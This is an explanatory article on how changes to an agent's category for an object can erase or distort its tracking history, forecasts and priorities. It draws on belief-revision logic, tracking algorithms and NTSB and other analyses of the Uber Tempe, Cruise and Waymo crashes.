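# What happens to an agent's accumulated beliefs when its category for an object keeps changing

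## What an agent stores about an object and how a change of category can damage it

Reclassification is a change in the category that an agent assigns to an object it has already observed. An agent here is any system that takes in observations and acts on them, such as a self-driving car, a household robot or a person. A category is the kind of thing the agent takes an object to be, such as a car, a bicycle or a pedestrian. Reclassification is common and mostly justified, since a closer look often corrects an earlier guess. But an agent may store much of what it believes about an object under the object's category, including where the object has been, how fast it moves, what it will do next and how much it matters. When the category changes from "car" to "bicycle", some of those beliefs may be lost, reset or distorted, even if they had nothing to do with the object being a car.

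This problem occurs in several fields under different names. Engineers who build driving software encounter it in tracking and forecasting. Logicians study a general version of it as belief revision. Theorists of artificial agents ask what an agent should aim for once the terms that defined its goal no longer fit its model of the world.

### The parts of an object record

Suppose a car is driving itself along an unlit road and its sensors pick up something ahead. The software takes the thing for a car. A moment later it cannot settle on anything and files the thing as unknown, and a moment after that it settles on a bicycle. (The software of an Uber test vehicle changed its classification of a pedestrian several times before the vehicle killed her in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, as Fortune (2019) reported.) By now the software may hold all of the following about the object:

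- an identifier, which is a number or code that stands for this object and no other, whatever it turns out to be
- past observations, such as where the sensors found it one second ago and two seconds ago
- a state estimate, meaning the current best figures for its position and velocity
- a category, or some degree of confidence in each of several categories
- forecasts of where it will go, which lean on the category because bicycles and cars move differently
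- a value or priority, such as how much room to leave it and how hard to brake for it

Real driving software keeps similar records. According to the Autoware Foundation, its open-source driving system, Autoware, stores a unique identifier for each recognized object, the probability that it exists, a category with a confidence level, its position, velocity and acceleration, a set of predicted paths and its shape. Some sensors score several categories from the start. In ROS, a widely used robotics framework, the format for one model of radar, *ContinentalArs548Object*, has a separate score from 0 to 100 for each of eight categories, including "unknown".

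The identifier and past observations don't depend on the category, but the forecasts and priority depend on it heavily. The state estimate often depends on it too, although it looks independent. ROS's *TrackedObjectKinematics* gives the example of software that infers a car's heading by assuming that cars are longer than they are wide. The software aligns the heading with the long side of the measured shape but doesn't determine which end is the front. If the object is no longer classified as a car, the reason for that heading is gone, although the number may stay in the record.

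A category list can itself contain value judgments. Most of the twelve categories in ROS's *ObjectClassification* are ordinary kinds of object, such as car, truck, bicycle, pedestrian and animal. The other three are "hazard", for anything that can endanger automated driving, "over-drivable", for things a car can safely drive over, such as a leaf, and "under-drivable", for things like an overpass. These three are judgments about what the car may do more than kinds of object, so a switch from "unknown" to "over-drivable" amounts to permission to drive over the thing.

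In tracking research, a detection is one observation of one object at one moment. It usually consists of a position, a size and a label, where the label is a classifier's output for that single observation. A track is the record an agent keeps for one object over time, with an identifier, a state estimate and a history. The history is the set of past observations that the agent can still use. Data association means deciding which new detection belongs to which existing track. *Beyond the Survey* (Ma, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement for video, in which a detector finds and labels the objects in each frame and an association step then links them to existing tracks, for instance by overlap or similar appearance. The association step also opens new tracks and closes inactive ones.

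Under the definitions in ROS's *Object*, an object detected in a single frame has a trustworthy position and shape and nothing else. Only an object tracked over several frames should also have a valid velocity and acceleration. With a camera, at least, speed has to be calculated from that history. If the thing on the dark road loses its track when it is reclassified as a bicycle, the car has the bicycle's position but no information that it is moving.

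All the tracks, a map of the surroundings, and some account of how things move make up the agent's world model, its internal model of what exists and how it changes. The agent uses this model to predict and plan.

### Three changes that look alike from inside

The agent may observe only that the label changed from "car" to "bicycle". At least three different things could have caused this.

The agent's guess may have changed while the object stayed the same, as when it mistakes a bicycle for a car. In that case the agent should keep the identifier, every past observation, and the position and speed it measured. It should discard everything it inferred from "car", including inferences about earlier times, because the object was never a car. It may also need to reinterpret old observations. A sideways drift that looked like measurement noise in a car could be a rider crossing the road.

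Or the object may really have changed kind, as when a pedestrian starts riding a bicycle. Here too the agent should keep the identifier and the history, but it should also keep the old category as a fact about the past. It should discard the forecast of someone walking, because the walking speed, though correct when measured, is now a poor guide to the next few seconds. Some data formats cannot record this kind of change. Waymo's *Motion* dataset, a collection of 103,354 twenty-second driving recordings for work on forecasting, stores each object's position, velocity and heading every tenth of a second but stores its type (vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist) only once for the whole track.

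Logicians have a name for each of these two cases. *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (Katsuno and Mendelzon, 1992) uses "revision" for taking in new information about a world that has stayed the same and "update" for taking in a change in the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) gives the example of a table known to hold either a book or a magazine, but not both. Someone who learns that there is a book on it can conclude that there is no magazine, but someone who learns that a person has since put a book there cannot. The distinction applies to objects on a road better than the formal theory of updating that came with it. As *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II* (Friedman and Halpern) shows, that theory depends on several strong assumptions that may limit its use in artificial intelligence.

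The remaining possibility is that the list of categories changed, although the object did nothing and nobody learned anything new about it. Researchers call the set of categories and entities an agent uses to describe the world its ontology, and replacing or revising that set is an ontology shift. Small shifts are routine. For example, a developer added a "bus" class to Autoware's *ObjectClassification.idl* on 16 November 2021, according to the file's history. Software that used the earlier list had to classify buses as something else. After such a change, an agent should keep its identifiers and observations, but it has to translate every rule, forecast and priority that mentions the old categories.

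Translation can fail when the shift is large. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) imagines an agent that knows classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a set temperature, which it understands in terms of how atoms move. Its designers then give it a quantum model of the world, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. Even the advice to keep the identifier fails here, because the identifier may no longer refer to anything.

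An agent might be able to tell which of these has happened from its old observations, but not from the label alone. If the earlier measurements fit a bicycle just as well as a car, the guess probably wavered. If the shape and motion fitted a pedestrian until a particular moment and a cyclist afterwards, something probably changed in the world. If hundreds of objects change category at the same instant, somebody probably edited the list. All three checks need the history, so an agent that clears it whenever the category changes can't use them to find out why the category changed.

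### How much an agent should give up

The dominant theory of belief revision is called AGM, after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. Its guiding idea is that an agent should give up beliefs only when something forces it to, and then as few as possible. Yet its standard rules for revision allow a reset, which means starting an estimate again from nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an agent could satisfy these rules even if, each time a new fact contradicted an old belief, it discarded everything it believed and kept only the new fact and its consequences. Later logicians added conditions that protect beliefs unrelated to the new information, and proved that these are compatible with the original rules. Under such a condition, an agent on the road that learned an object was a bicycle could change its forecast and the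 object's priority, but would keep its belief about where the object was two seconds ago.

If an object's label goes from "bicycle" to "unknown" and back to "bicycle", whether the agent should restore everything it had inferred from "bicycle" depends on why the label went away. Under AGM's recovery rule, removing a belief and then putting it back restores all the original beliefs. That seems right for someone who stops believing she has a dollar in her pocket and then believes it again. In the encyclopedia's counterexample, a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then finds out that the book is a novel and stops believing that Cleopatra had any children. When a reliable source tells her that Cleopatra did have a child, she should believe that, but she has no reason to believe again in both the son and the daughter. Similarly, the agent can restore its whole forecast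 for the bicycle if a passing truck briefly hid it, but shouldn't if the label dropped out because the sensor was faulty.

### How beliefs get damaged

The most visible damage is a record that splits in two. Some trackers match a detection only to a track of the same category. *CORT* (2024), which presents a tracker for small onboard computers, gives an example in which a detector mislabels a tracked car as a bus. The car's track has no matching detection and the "bus" detection has no matching track, so the software opens a new tentative track. The original object now seems to have disappeared, and the new track has none of its history. The effects outlast the mistake by several time steps, and the exact number depends on the tracker's settings.

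An identity switch occurs when a tracker gives one real object a different track identifier. *Towards Generalizable Multi-Object Tracking* (2024) shows this happening to a red bus in traffic footage. An existing tracker, GHOST, lost the bus for a while, gave it a new identity and misclassified it. The paper attributes the switch to the detector's wrong class. The paper's own tracker, running on the same detections, followed the bus throughout and corrected the class errors. A wrong label therefore does not have to break an object's record, and much depends on how the tracker uses the label.

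Identity switches can also happen without a wrong label. *Calibrating Track-Query Updates at Test Time for Multi-Object Tracking* (2026) examined switches in videos of dancers, where everyone in view is a person. The tracker's internal description of a dancer changed more than twice as much from frame to frame shortly before a switch as in stable stretches. A count of identity switches is therefore a poor measure of the harm caused by changes of category.

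A change of category can also do harm when the record survives intact. The object keeps its identifier and its old positions stay in memory, but the forecasting component uses only the observations made since the category last changed. A bicycle that the sensors have followed for three seconds then gets the same forecast as one that has just appeared. This is harder to notice than a split, because every identifier is correct.

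A change of category can also change the forecast from a path along the lane to a path across it, without any new information about how the object is moving. Sometimes the forecast should change, because if the object is a bicycle, a forecast for bicycles is better. But if the category keeps changing and the forecast changes with it, the car may brake, release and brake again. The change also does harm when the new forecast discards a measured speed that should constrain any forecast, whatever the category.

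The value an agent attaches to an object can jump in the same way when the object's category changes. Engineers may have set the agent's priorities by hand, or the agent may be a value learner, which infers what to aim for from data or from people instead of starting with a full specification. For example, it might learn from human drivers to leave a wide margin around pedestrians. If a person's label then changes from "pedestrian" to "unknown", the margin may shrink, even though the person is as easy to injure as before.

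### Holding a category too firmly

An agent that is slow to change its mind about what a thing is may have trouble identifying it, as people do. *Object identification in preschool children and adults* (Bernstein, Loftus and Meltzoff, 2005) begins with a traveller who spots something far down a road. If she first sees it at 60 meters, it has to come closer before she can identify it than if she first sees it at 30 meters. The usual explanation is that her early wrong guesses interfere with recognizing it.

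Their experiment used 48 line drawings of common objects and tested 16 three-year-olds, 16 four-year-olds, 16 five-year-olds and 16 adults. Each drawing became clearer in steps, starting either from the worst of 30 degraded versions or from about halfway. In every age group, and for all four ways of degrading the picture, people who started from the worst version needed a clearer picture to name the object, even though they had seen more versions of it. They had also spent half as long on each version, because the researchers kept the total viewing time equal. Bernstein and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with equal time per version.

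Psychologists disagree about the mechanism. Jerome Bruner and Mary Potter, who ran the classic experiment in 1964, thought people hold on to a wrong answer until something plainly contradicts it. *Object Recognition's Garden Path* (Rohrlich, Huang and colleagues, 2020) recounts that others attribute the delay to "competitive activation", in which interpretations compete with one another. If that is right, an observer could be slow without ever having committed to an interpretation.

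Something similar happens when a language model has to reinterpret a request rather than an object. In *Clarification Is Not Correction*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) gave two older Google models writing, planning and coding tasks in which one message made an ambiguous request and another clarified it. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded on 50.0% of tasks when the clarification came first and 42.8% when the ambiguous request came first, although it had equivalent information by the end. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 55.4% to 45.7%. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gap may come from models giving more weight to what they read last, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the judge. Still, the answers often kept traces of the abandoned interpretation, and coding answers kept about twice as much of it as writing answers did. Lin and colleagues think this is because an early assumption in code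 becomes part of the program's structure, which makes it harder to correct later. A driving system that has planned a route around a "parked car" might have similar difficulty correcting its plan.

Averaging labels over time can reduce flicker, but it doesn't protect an agent from a classifier's consistent errors. *Multi-Object Tracking Consistently Improves Wildlife Inference* (2026) combines a classifier's probabilities across all the frames in which a tracker follows an animal, and warns that this can reinforce the classifier's systematic biases, particularly for rare species. If the classifier makes the same mistake in every frame, the agent will be more certain of it after thirty frames than after one.

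The NTSB calculates that the car would have taken 2.1 seconds to stop from 44 mph with maximum braking, which police tests put at 0.92 g on that road. Because the car slows as it brakes, it would have covered only about 70 feet in that time, a distance it covers in 1.1 seconds at a steady 44 mph. Maximum braking could therefore have started as late as 1.1 seconds before impact and still prevented the collision, ignoring any delay in the brakes.

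Uber did not allow its software to brake that hard. It limited braking to 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g) and let it build up by only 5 metres per second squared each second. Stopping within those limits takes about 134 feet, so the software had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact. (The match with the NTSB's figure is a coincidence.) By the time she overlapped the car's lane, 1.5 seconds before impact, it was too late for a full stop within these limits. A forecast from her movement 3.9 seconds before impact would have left 1.8 seconds to spare.

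## Driving crashes in which an object's history was lost or ignored

The Uber crash in Tempe is an unusually well-documented case of software that ignored an object's past because the object's label had changed. Investigators published the design rule that caused this, along with a log of how the software labelled the pedestrian and forecast her path in the seconds before the car hit her. Two later cases, involving the robotaxi companies Cruise and Waymo, look similar but have different causes.

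### The Tempe crash

The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a 49-year-old woman was walking a bicycle across North Mill Avenue, away from any crosswalk, when she was hit by a Volvo sport utility vehicle running Uber's experimental driving software. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The car was travelling at about 44 mph in the right-hand of two through lanes, and the woman was crossing from its left to its right. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. It never identified her as a pedestrian, and the car was still going 39 mph when it hit her.

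The software detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It could classify an object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", meaning unknown. It predicted the object's path from a goal and a tracking history. The goal depended on the object's classification and position, so the software would normally assign a vehicle in a travel lane the goal of driving along that lane. The tracking history listed the places where the software had already detected the object.

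When an object's classification changed, the software stopped using the tracking history and relied only on the object's goal. An object classified as "other" had no goal either, because the software couldn't know where an unknown object was likely to be heading. The software treated such an object as static, even if it was moving, and didn't consider it a possible obstacle unless it was directly in the car's path.

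A correct classification would have solved only part of the problem. Uber's design made no provision for people crossing outside a crosswalk, so the software assigned them no goal. It could still predict that such a person would cross the road, but only from their observed speed, and only while it continually detected them and classified them as a pedestrian.

The NTSB reconstructed the following sequence from the car's data. The table lists only the changes, so each label and path holds until the next row.

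| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Response to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None; not in the car's path | None; radar estimates her speed |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Static; not in the car's path | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static; not in the car's path | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left through lane, beside the car | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between static and along the left through lane | None |
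| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static; not in the car's path | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left through lane, beside the car | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Static; partly in the car's path | Plan to steer around her on the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane; fully in its path | Steering plan no longer possible; software suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane; fully in its path | Audible alert; plan to slow down gradually |
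| 0.02 | – | – | Operator takes the steering wheel |

The car was already slowing slightly by 1.5 seconds before impact, but only because its route included a right turn at the next intersection.

The missing velocity was especially harmful at that moment. The software had no history or goal for the unknown object partly in the car's lane, so it treated the object as static and planned to pass it on the right. But she was walking to the right, so the plan would have taken the car toward the space she was about to occupy. The plan no longer worked 0.3 seconds later.

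The software also applied the design rule inconsistently. When the label changed to "vehicle" at 4.2 seconds and to "bicycle" at 2.6 seconds, it at first predicted that she would stay where she was. When the label changed to "bicycle" again at 1.2 seconds, it immediately gave her a goal despite the missing history, and finally predicted that she would be in the car's path. But it wrongly expected her to travel along the lane instead of across it.

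### Whether the software kept one record of her or several

It is unclear what happened to the pedestrian's record inside the software. The NTSB writes that the system "continued to track the pedestrian until the crash", but also that it "perceived the pedestrian as a new object" each time the classification changed.

These statements are compatible if the software kept one track for her and the forecasting component didn't use any position from before the latest change. The design rule fits this reading, since it concerns what the software considered when it generated a new path. But in the log, her tracking history is listed as "unavailable" after a change, and her velocity at 5.2 seconds as impossible to determine. That sounds more like a tracker that dropped her old track and started a new one, as in the example of the car that a detector mislabels as a bus.

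How to avoid the same fault depends on whether the track survived. If it did, the repair is to let the forecasting component read all of it. If the software kept opening new tracks, it stored her past positions in records it no longer connected with her, and the repair has to start with how it matches detections to tracks.

The change of label may not have caused the loss of her history every time. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual report from the same investigation, describes the detection at 5.2 seconds as the first time lidar detected her. Radar had detected her and estimated her speed 0.4 seconds earlier, but that estimate apparently did not carry over. The software gave some tracking methods priority over others, so her history may have been lost because a different sensor took over.

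### What her past positions would have revealed

Her past positions were probably enough to forecast the collision in time. The estimate that follows is rough arithmetic from the distances and times the NTSB published, and the NTSB did not make it.

At the crash site the northbound road was 51 feet wide. Two through lanes of 13.6 feet each and a 4-foot bicycle lane leave 19.8 feet for the left-turn lanes beside the median. The pedestrian was about 10 feet from the median at 5.6 seconds before impact. At 3.9 seconds she had just entered the left through lane, so she was about 19.8 feet out. If she walked straight across at a constant speed:

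- her speed was (19.8 − 10) ÷ (5.6 − 3.9) ≈ 5.8 feet per second
- she needed 13.6 ÷ 5.8 ≈ 2.3 seconds to cross the left through lane
- she reached the edge of the car's lane 3.9 − 2.3 ≈ 1.6 seconds before impact

This is close to the time in the log, where the software first recorded her as partly in the car's path at 1.5 seconds. The same speed would put her about 9 feet into the car's lane at impact, a little to the right of its middle, which fits the damage slightly to the right of the car's centre. The result depends on a rounded starting position. If she was 9 feet from the median at first detection, she reached the lane at about 1.8 seconds, and if she was 11 feet from it, at about 1.3 seconds.

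A straight-line forecast of her movement, made 3.9 seconds before the collision, would have predicted it. The forecast would have put her in the car's lane from 1.6 seconds before the car arrived until 0.8 seconds after.

How much warning the car needed depends on how hard it could brake. Police measured maximum braking on that road at 0.92 g (0.92 times the acceleration due to gravity), and the NTSB calculates that the car would have taken 2.1 seconds to stop from 44 mph at that rate. Because it would have been slowing throughout, it would have travelled only about 70 feet in that time, a distance it would cover in 1.1 seconds at a steady 44 mph. Maximum braking could therefore have started as late as 1.1 seconds before impact, ignoring any delay in the brakes.

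Uber did not allow its software to brake that hard. It limited braking to 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g), and the braking could increase by only 5 metres per second squared each second. Stopping within those limits takes about 134 feet, so the software had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact, which matches the NTSB's figure only by coincidence. By the time the pedestrian overlapped the car's lane, 1.5 seconds before impact, it was too late to stop fully within these limits. If the software had forecast her path from her movement at 3.9 seconds, it would have had 1.8 seconds to spare.

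Retained history might not have saved her. The label stayed "bicycle" from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, so for about a second nothing erased her history. At 5.8 feet per second, she moved about 6 feet sideways in that time, from near the middle of the left through lane to its edge. Yet the software changed its forecast only once, at 2.5 seconds, when it stopped treating the bicycle as static and predicted that it would travel along the lane. It kept that prediction until the label changed again.

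The NTSB notes that the prediction process used more factors than the log lists, so the reason for the forecast is uncertain. The simplest explanation is that the goal the system attached to the label "bicycle" outweighed a second of sideways movement. Perhaps four seconds would have outweighed the goal, but the log can't confirm this. The system may have needed to give her history more weight in the forecast, as well as keep that history when her label changed.

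### The other causes in Tempe

The NTSB attributes the failed prediction to a combination of three problems. The software could not identify her as a pedestrian, did not use the history of objects whose classification had changed, and could not give a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. The NTSB doesn't rank these reasons, and they are hard to separate. Allowing pedestrians that goal would not have helped while the software was classifying her as a vehicle or a bicycle. But a stable "pedestrian" label could have been enough even under the existing rules, because the software could then have used her observed speed.

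Uber knew that its test vehicles could encounter people crossing away from crosswalks. The vehicles had driven the route about 50,000 times, Uber's operators had reported meeting such pedestrians, and its training covered them. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed the foreseeable risk from its software's limitations.

Even after the software detected the emergency, it didn't brake, because Uber had programmed it to suppress braking for one second whenever avoiding a collision required more than the permitted braking. Uber was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the software didn't alert the operator when the pause began. If the permitted braking still couldn't prevent the crash after that second, the software would sound an alert and slow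 the car gradually, rather than brake hard to make the impact less severe.

Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking while its software was driving, partly because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its braking system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally. The crash could therefore probably have been avoided without changing how Uber's software handled her history.

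The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. She was streaming a television show on her phone, and looked down about 6 seconds before impact and up about 1 second before it. The NTSB judged that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, which the NTSB attributed to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

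The statement of probable cause does not include the design rule. The log is good evidence that the software repeatedly discarded information it needed, but it doesn't show that keeping that information would have been enough to prevent the death.

### Uber's repair and the simulation of it

After the crash, Uber changed its software to predict an object's path from both its classification and all its previous locations, even when the classification changed. Uber also added crossing mid-block to the goals the software could assign to pedestrians, removed the one-second suppression of braking, and allowed emergency braking even when it could only make a crash less severe.

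The company then ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the software. It told the NTSB that the new version classified the woman as a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact. The software predicted that she would cross into the car's path, and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before impact and prevented the crash.

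This is encouraging, but we can't tell from it what the retained history contributed. The new version included "other changes" besides the ones the NTSB lists, and Uber had planned some of the changes before the crash. More importantly, the new software identified her correctly with 4.5 seconds to go. If the label then stayed "pedestrian", the software never had to carry her history across another change of category, and the simulation hardly tested the new rule.

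A better test would replay the original sequence of wrong labels and change only how the software handles an object's history. If the software then predicted that the "bicycle" would cross the road, the retained history would be the reason. A second run could keep the old rule for handling history and add only the new classifier. The NTSB describes no such comparison.

### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, an empty driverless car in San Francisco, owned by the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, tracked a pedestrian correctly for more than half a minute and then lost track of her. A human driver in the next lane had hit the woman and thrown her into the Cruise car's path. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped, and then moved off with her underneath. She was seriously injured.

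*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from two documents that Cruise commissioned. One is an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, mostly about how Cruise dealt with regulators. The other is a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Cruise (2024) filed both with the California Public Utilities Commission.

The software began tracking the woman 38.3 seconds before the Cruise car hit her. She later entered a crosswalk on the far side of an intersection, against a "Do Not Walk" signal, crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the next one, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Cruise car kept accelerating toward the crosswalk while she was in its lane, because its forecasting model predicted that she would be out of the lane by the time it arrived. By 4.8 seconds before impact, its forecasts for her and for a Nissan in the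 next lane were consistent with a collision between the two, but the software did not account for that possibility or for what would happen to her if they collided.

In Koopman's timeline, a Nissan hit the pedestrian 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. The Cruise software dropped its track of her 2.0 seconds before the second impact, then classified and tracked her only intermittently. She landed in the car's lane at 0.78 seconds before that impact, and the software correctly classified her for the last time at 0.3 seconds. At 0.25 seconds it issued steering and braking commands because it had detected occupied space ahead, but it had no reliable track of the person there. The car hit her at 18.6 mph.

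The car came to a stop 1.78 seconds after impact and started moving again about a twentieth of a second later to pull over to the side of the road. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Her feet and lower legs were visible throughout to a camera on the car's left side. The software briefly detected her legs but neither classified nor tracked them. It eventually stopped the car because one wheel's rotation no longer matched the others, which it registered as degraded performance. Koopman writes that the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

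He describes the car's behaviour as consistent with "forgetting" that a pedestrian was nearby. That would resemble the Tempe crash, but the technical analysis that Cruise released points to a different fault. Exponent concluded that the intermittent classification did not contribute to the car's decision to move off. When choosing how to respond to a collision, the software treated both pedestrians and unclassified objects as vulnerable road users, so losing the pedestrian's label made no difference at this stage. Uber's software, by contrast, assumed that unknown objects were static and usually ignored them.

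The harmful error was in the software's estimate of the woman's position. To determine which side of the car had struck something, the software used the object track from just before the impact. By then, the car's own body blocked the relevant lidar sensors' view of the woman except for her raised leg, which was bent out toward the next lane. The software wrongly placed her at the side of the car and classified the collision as a side impact. It responded to this kind of side impact by pulling over, whereas a frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop.

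A map error made things worse. The car was already in the outermost lane, where the pullover rule allowed it to stop, but the map had the edge of that lane wrong, so the software did not accept the car's position as a suitable place to stay. Inaccurate tracking contributed to the dragging, according to Exponent, but the crash is weak evidence about changes of category.

### Whether Cruise could have kept track of her

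Some Cruise staff thought it was unreasonable to expect the software to track a pedestrian through such an impact, and Koopman recounts that they used phrases such as "unrealistic" and "insane hypothetical". Their objection was reasonable for the first few seconds, because a person thrown over the roof of a car doesn't move like someone walking, and the pedestrian was in the Cruise car's lane for less than a second before it hit her.

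Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her completely only if it had started braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, when she landed in its lane. Exponent thought a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Cruise went further in its own summary and wrote that its car "unavoidably struck her".

Koopman disagrees. By Exponent's own figures, the car would have avoided the impact if it had responded as soon as she entered its lane, and a slightly later response could have made the impact less severe. He also thinks the car had reason to be cautious earlier, because it had tracked a pedestrian who stopped in traffic, and its camera then recorded the Nissan hitting her a few feet away. Exponent accepts that some drivers would have braked at that point. Still, a car that did nothing until she landed had to respond immediately to avoid hitting her, so it is hard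 to blame the initial impact on tracking alone.

The staff's objection is much weaker for what happened next, because the car could have stayed put without an accurate path for a tumbling body. The software needed only a record that a pedestrian had been a few feet away, that the car had then hit something, and that it no longer had a reliable position for her. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Koopman recommends that after a crash, an automated car locate every vulnerable road user, including anyone who might be underneath it, before it moves. To follow that advice, software would have to keep a lost pedestrian in its world model, with her position marked as unknown, instead of deleting her when tracking fails.

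Cruise chose a narrower repair, an update to the part of its driving software that detects collisions. With the update, the car would have stayed where it was after the October crash. In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the company recalled 950 units of the software and mentioned no change to how it tracks pedestrians. Cruise estimated that, without the repair, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, had been investigating whether Cruise's vehicles were cautious enough around pedestrians. It closed the investigation with the recall.

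Outsiders can't check exactly how the track failed, because Cruise redacted much of Exponent's analysis. Koopman advises readers to assume that both documents present the most favourable picture possible, because Cruise was trying to regain the trust of regulators and the public.

### Waymo's towed pickup

A forecast can also be wrong when nothing suggests that the software changed an object's label or lost track of it. On 11 December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024). The tow truck was driving straight along a shared turn lane in the middle of the road. The pickup trailed at an angle and stuck out into the lane to the right, where the Waymo car was approaching from behind. The car's front left corner struck the pickup, and the tow truck kept going. Several minutes later, a second Waymo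 car hit the same pickup. Both cars hit it at low relative speed, and nobody was hurt.

Waymo attributes the fault to an incorrect prediction of how the towed vehicle would move. The error occurred when a towed vehicle's rearmost wheels were turned, which kept it at an angle instead of directly behind the vehicle towing it. Waymo doesn't explain why its software made this error, mention any change of classification, or say whether the software represented the tow truck and the pickup as one object or two.

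The software may well have classified the pickup correctly as a vehicle throughout. Vehicles usually travel in the direction they are facing, and a forecast that relied too heavily on this would fail for a pickup moving backwards at an angle. If that is what happened, the fault resembles the second one in Tempe, when the label stayed "bicycle" and the software still predicted that the pedestrian would follow the lane. The pickup had been holding its odd angle, so a forecast that extended its recent movement might have done better. Protecting an object's history from changes of label would not help here unless the forecast also gave that history enough weight.

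The second collision also shows that one car's record of an object is not necessarily available to another. The second car made the same mistake about the pickup several minutes after the first car had hit it. Waymo then updated the software in all 444 affected vehicles between 20 December 2023 and 12 January 2024.

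## How a tracker decides that a relabelled detection is the same object

Changing an object's label can break its track at the matching step, as happened with the car that a detector mislabelled as a bus. It is unclear whether this happened in Tempe or whether Uber's software lost the history later, in forecasting. Other developers have published their matching rules in enough detail to work out how a changed label affects matching.

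### One cycle of a tracker

Trackers usually run a detector and then an association step, an arrangement called tracking by detection. At ten frames a second, the tracker repeats the following cycle for each frame.

It begins by predicting where each tracked object should be now. The usual tool is the Kalman filter, an algorithm that keeps a best estimate and its uncertainty, and corrects both whenever a measurement arrives. Osterburg, Schütte and Bertram (2026), in *CANMOT*, use a version that assumes constant velocity. It has two equations for prediction:

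- x′ = F x
- P′ = F P Fᵀ + Q

Here x is the list of estimated quantities, such as position, size, velocity and heading, and x′ is the prediction for the new frame. The matrix F moves the position forward by velocity times the time step and leaves everything else unchanged, so a walker at 10 metres with a velocity of 1.4 m/s should be at 10.14 metres a tenth of a second later. The matrix P holds the uncertainty of the estimates, P′ is its predicted value, and Fᵀ is F with rows and columns swapped. Q, the process noise, adds uncertainty for whatever the model leaves out, such as braking and turning.

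The tracker then excludes pairs of track and detection that cannot plausibly belong together, a step called gating. A common test is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a detection is from the predicted position in units of the expected error. A detection one metre away is a poor match if the expected error is 0.2 metres, but a good one if the expected error is one metre.

The tracker then scores the remaining pairs by overlap or appearance and picks the set of matches with the highest total. Suppose track A scores 0.9 with detection 1 and 0.8 with detection 2, while track B scores 0.7 and 0.1. Taking the best pair first would match A with 1 and leave B with 2, for a total of 1.0. Matching A with 2 and B with 1 gives 1.5, so the tracker chooses those matches.

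Each matched track then gets an update from its detection:

- K = P′Hᵀ (H P′ Hᵀ + R)⁻¹
- x = x′ + K (z − H x′)
- P = (I − K H) P′

The measurement is z, and the matrix H picks out the quantities the detector measures. R is the measurement noise, meaning the detector's expected error. I is the identity matrix, and ⁻¹ denotes the matrix inverse. K, the Kalman gain, sets how far the estimate moves toward the measurement. For a single quantity with a predicted variance of 0.27 and a measurement variance of 0.09, the gain is 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.09) = 0.75, so the new estimate lies three quarters of the way from the prediction to the measurement.

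Finally, the tracker handles the detections and tracks it couldn't match. MathWorks' *trackerGNN* starts a new track for a detection that fits no existing one, and treats the new track as tentative until it has collected enough detections. It deletes a track that goes unmatched for too long.

This cycle doesn't require a category. An older design document from Autoware lists only two limits on a match, on distance and on the ratio of the two areas. Matching by position can also work when the labels are badly wrong. In an example from *Multi-Object Tracking Consistently Improves Wildlife Inference*, a classifier mistook a rabbit for a swan and then a cat, but a tracker that compared only the centres of the boxes kept following the animal.

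### Where the category enters

The strictest way to use categories is to run a separate tracker for each category. WATonomous' *Multi-Object Tracking*, a package from a student self-driving team, uses one shared tracker by default but offers this as an option. With the option on, it separates detections by category before tracking and gives each tracker its own range of identifiers. If a truck's label changes to "bus", the bus tracker has no record of the object and starts a new track. The truck tracker keeps the old track for up to 30 frames, or one second at the default frame rate. If the label changes back in that time, the old track can resume.

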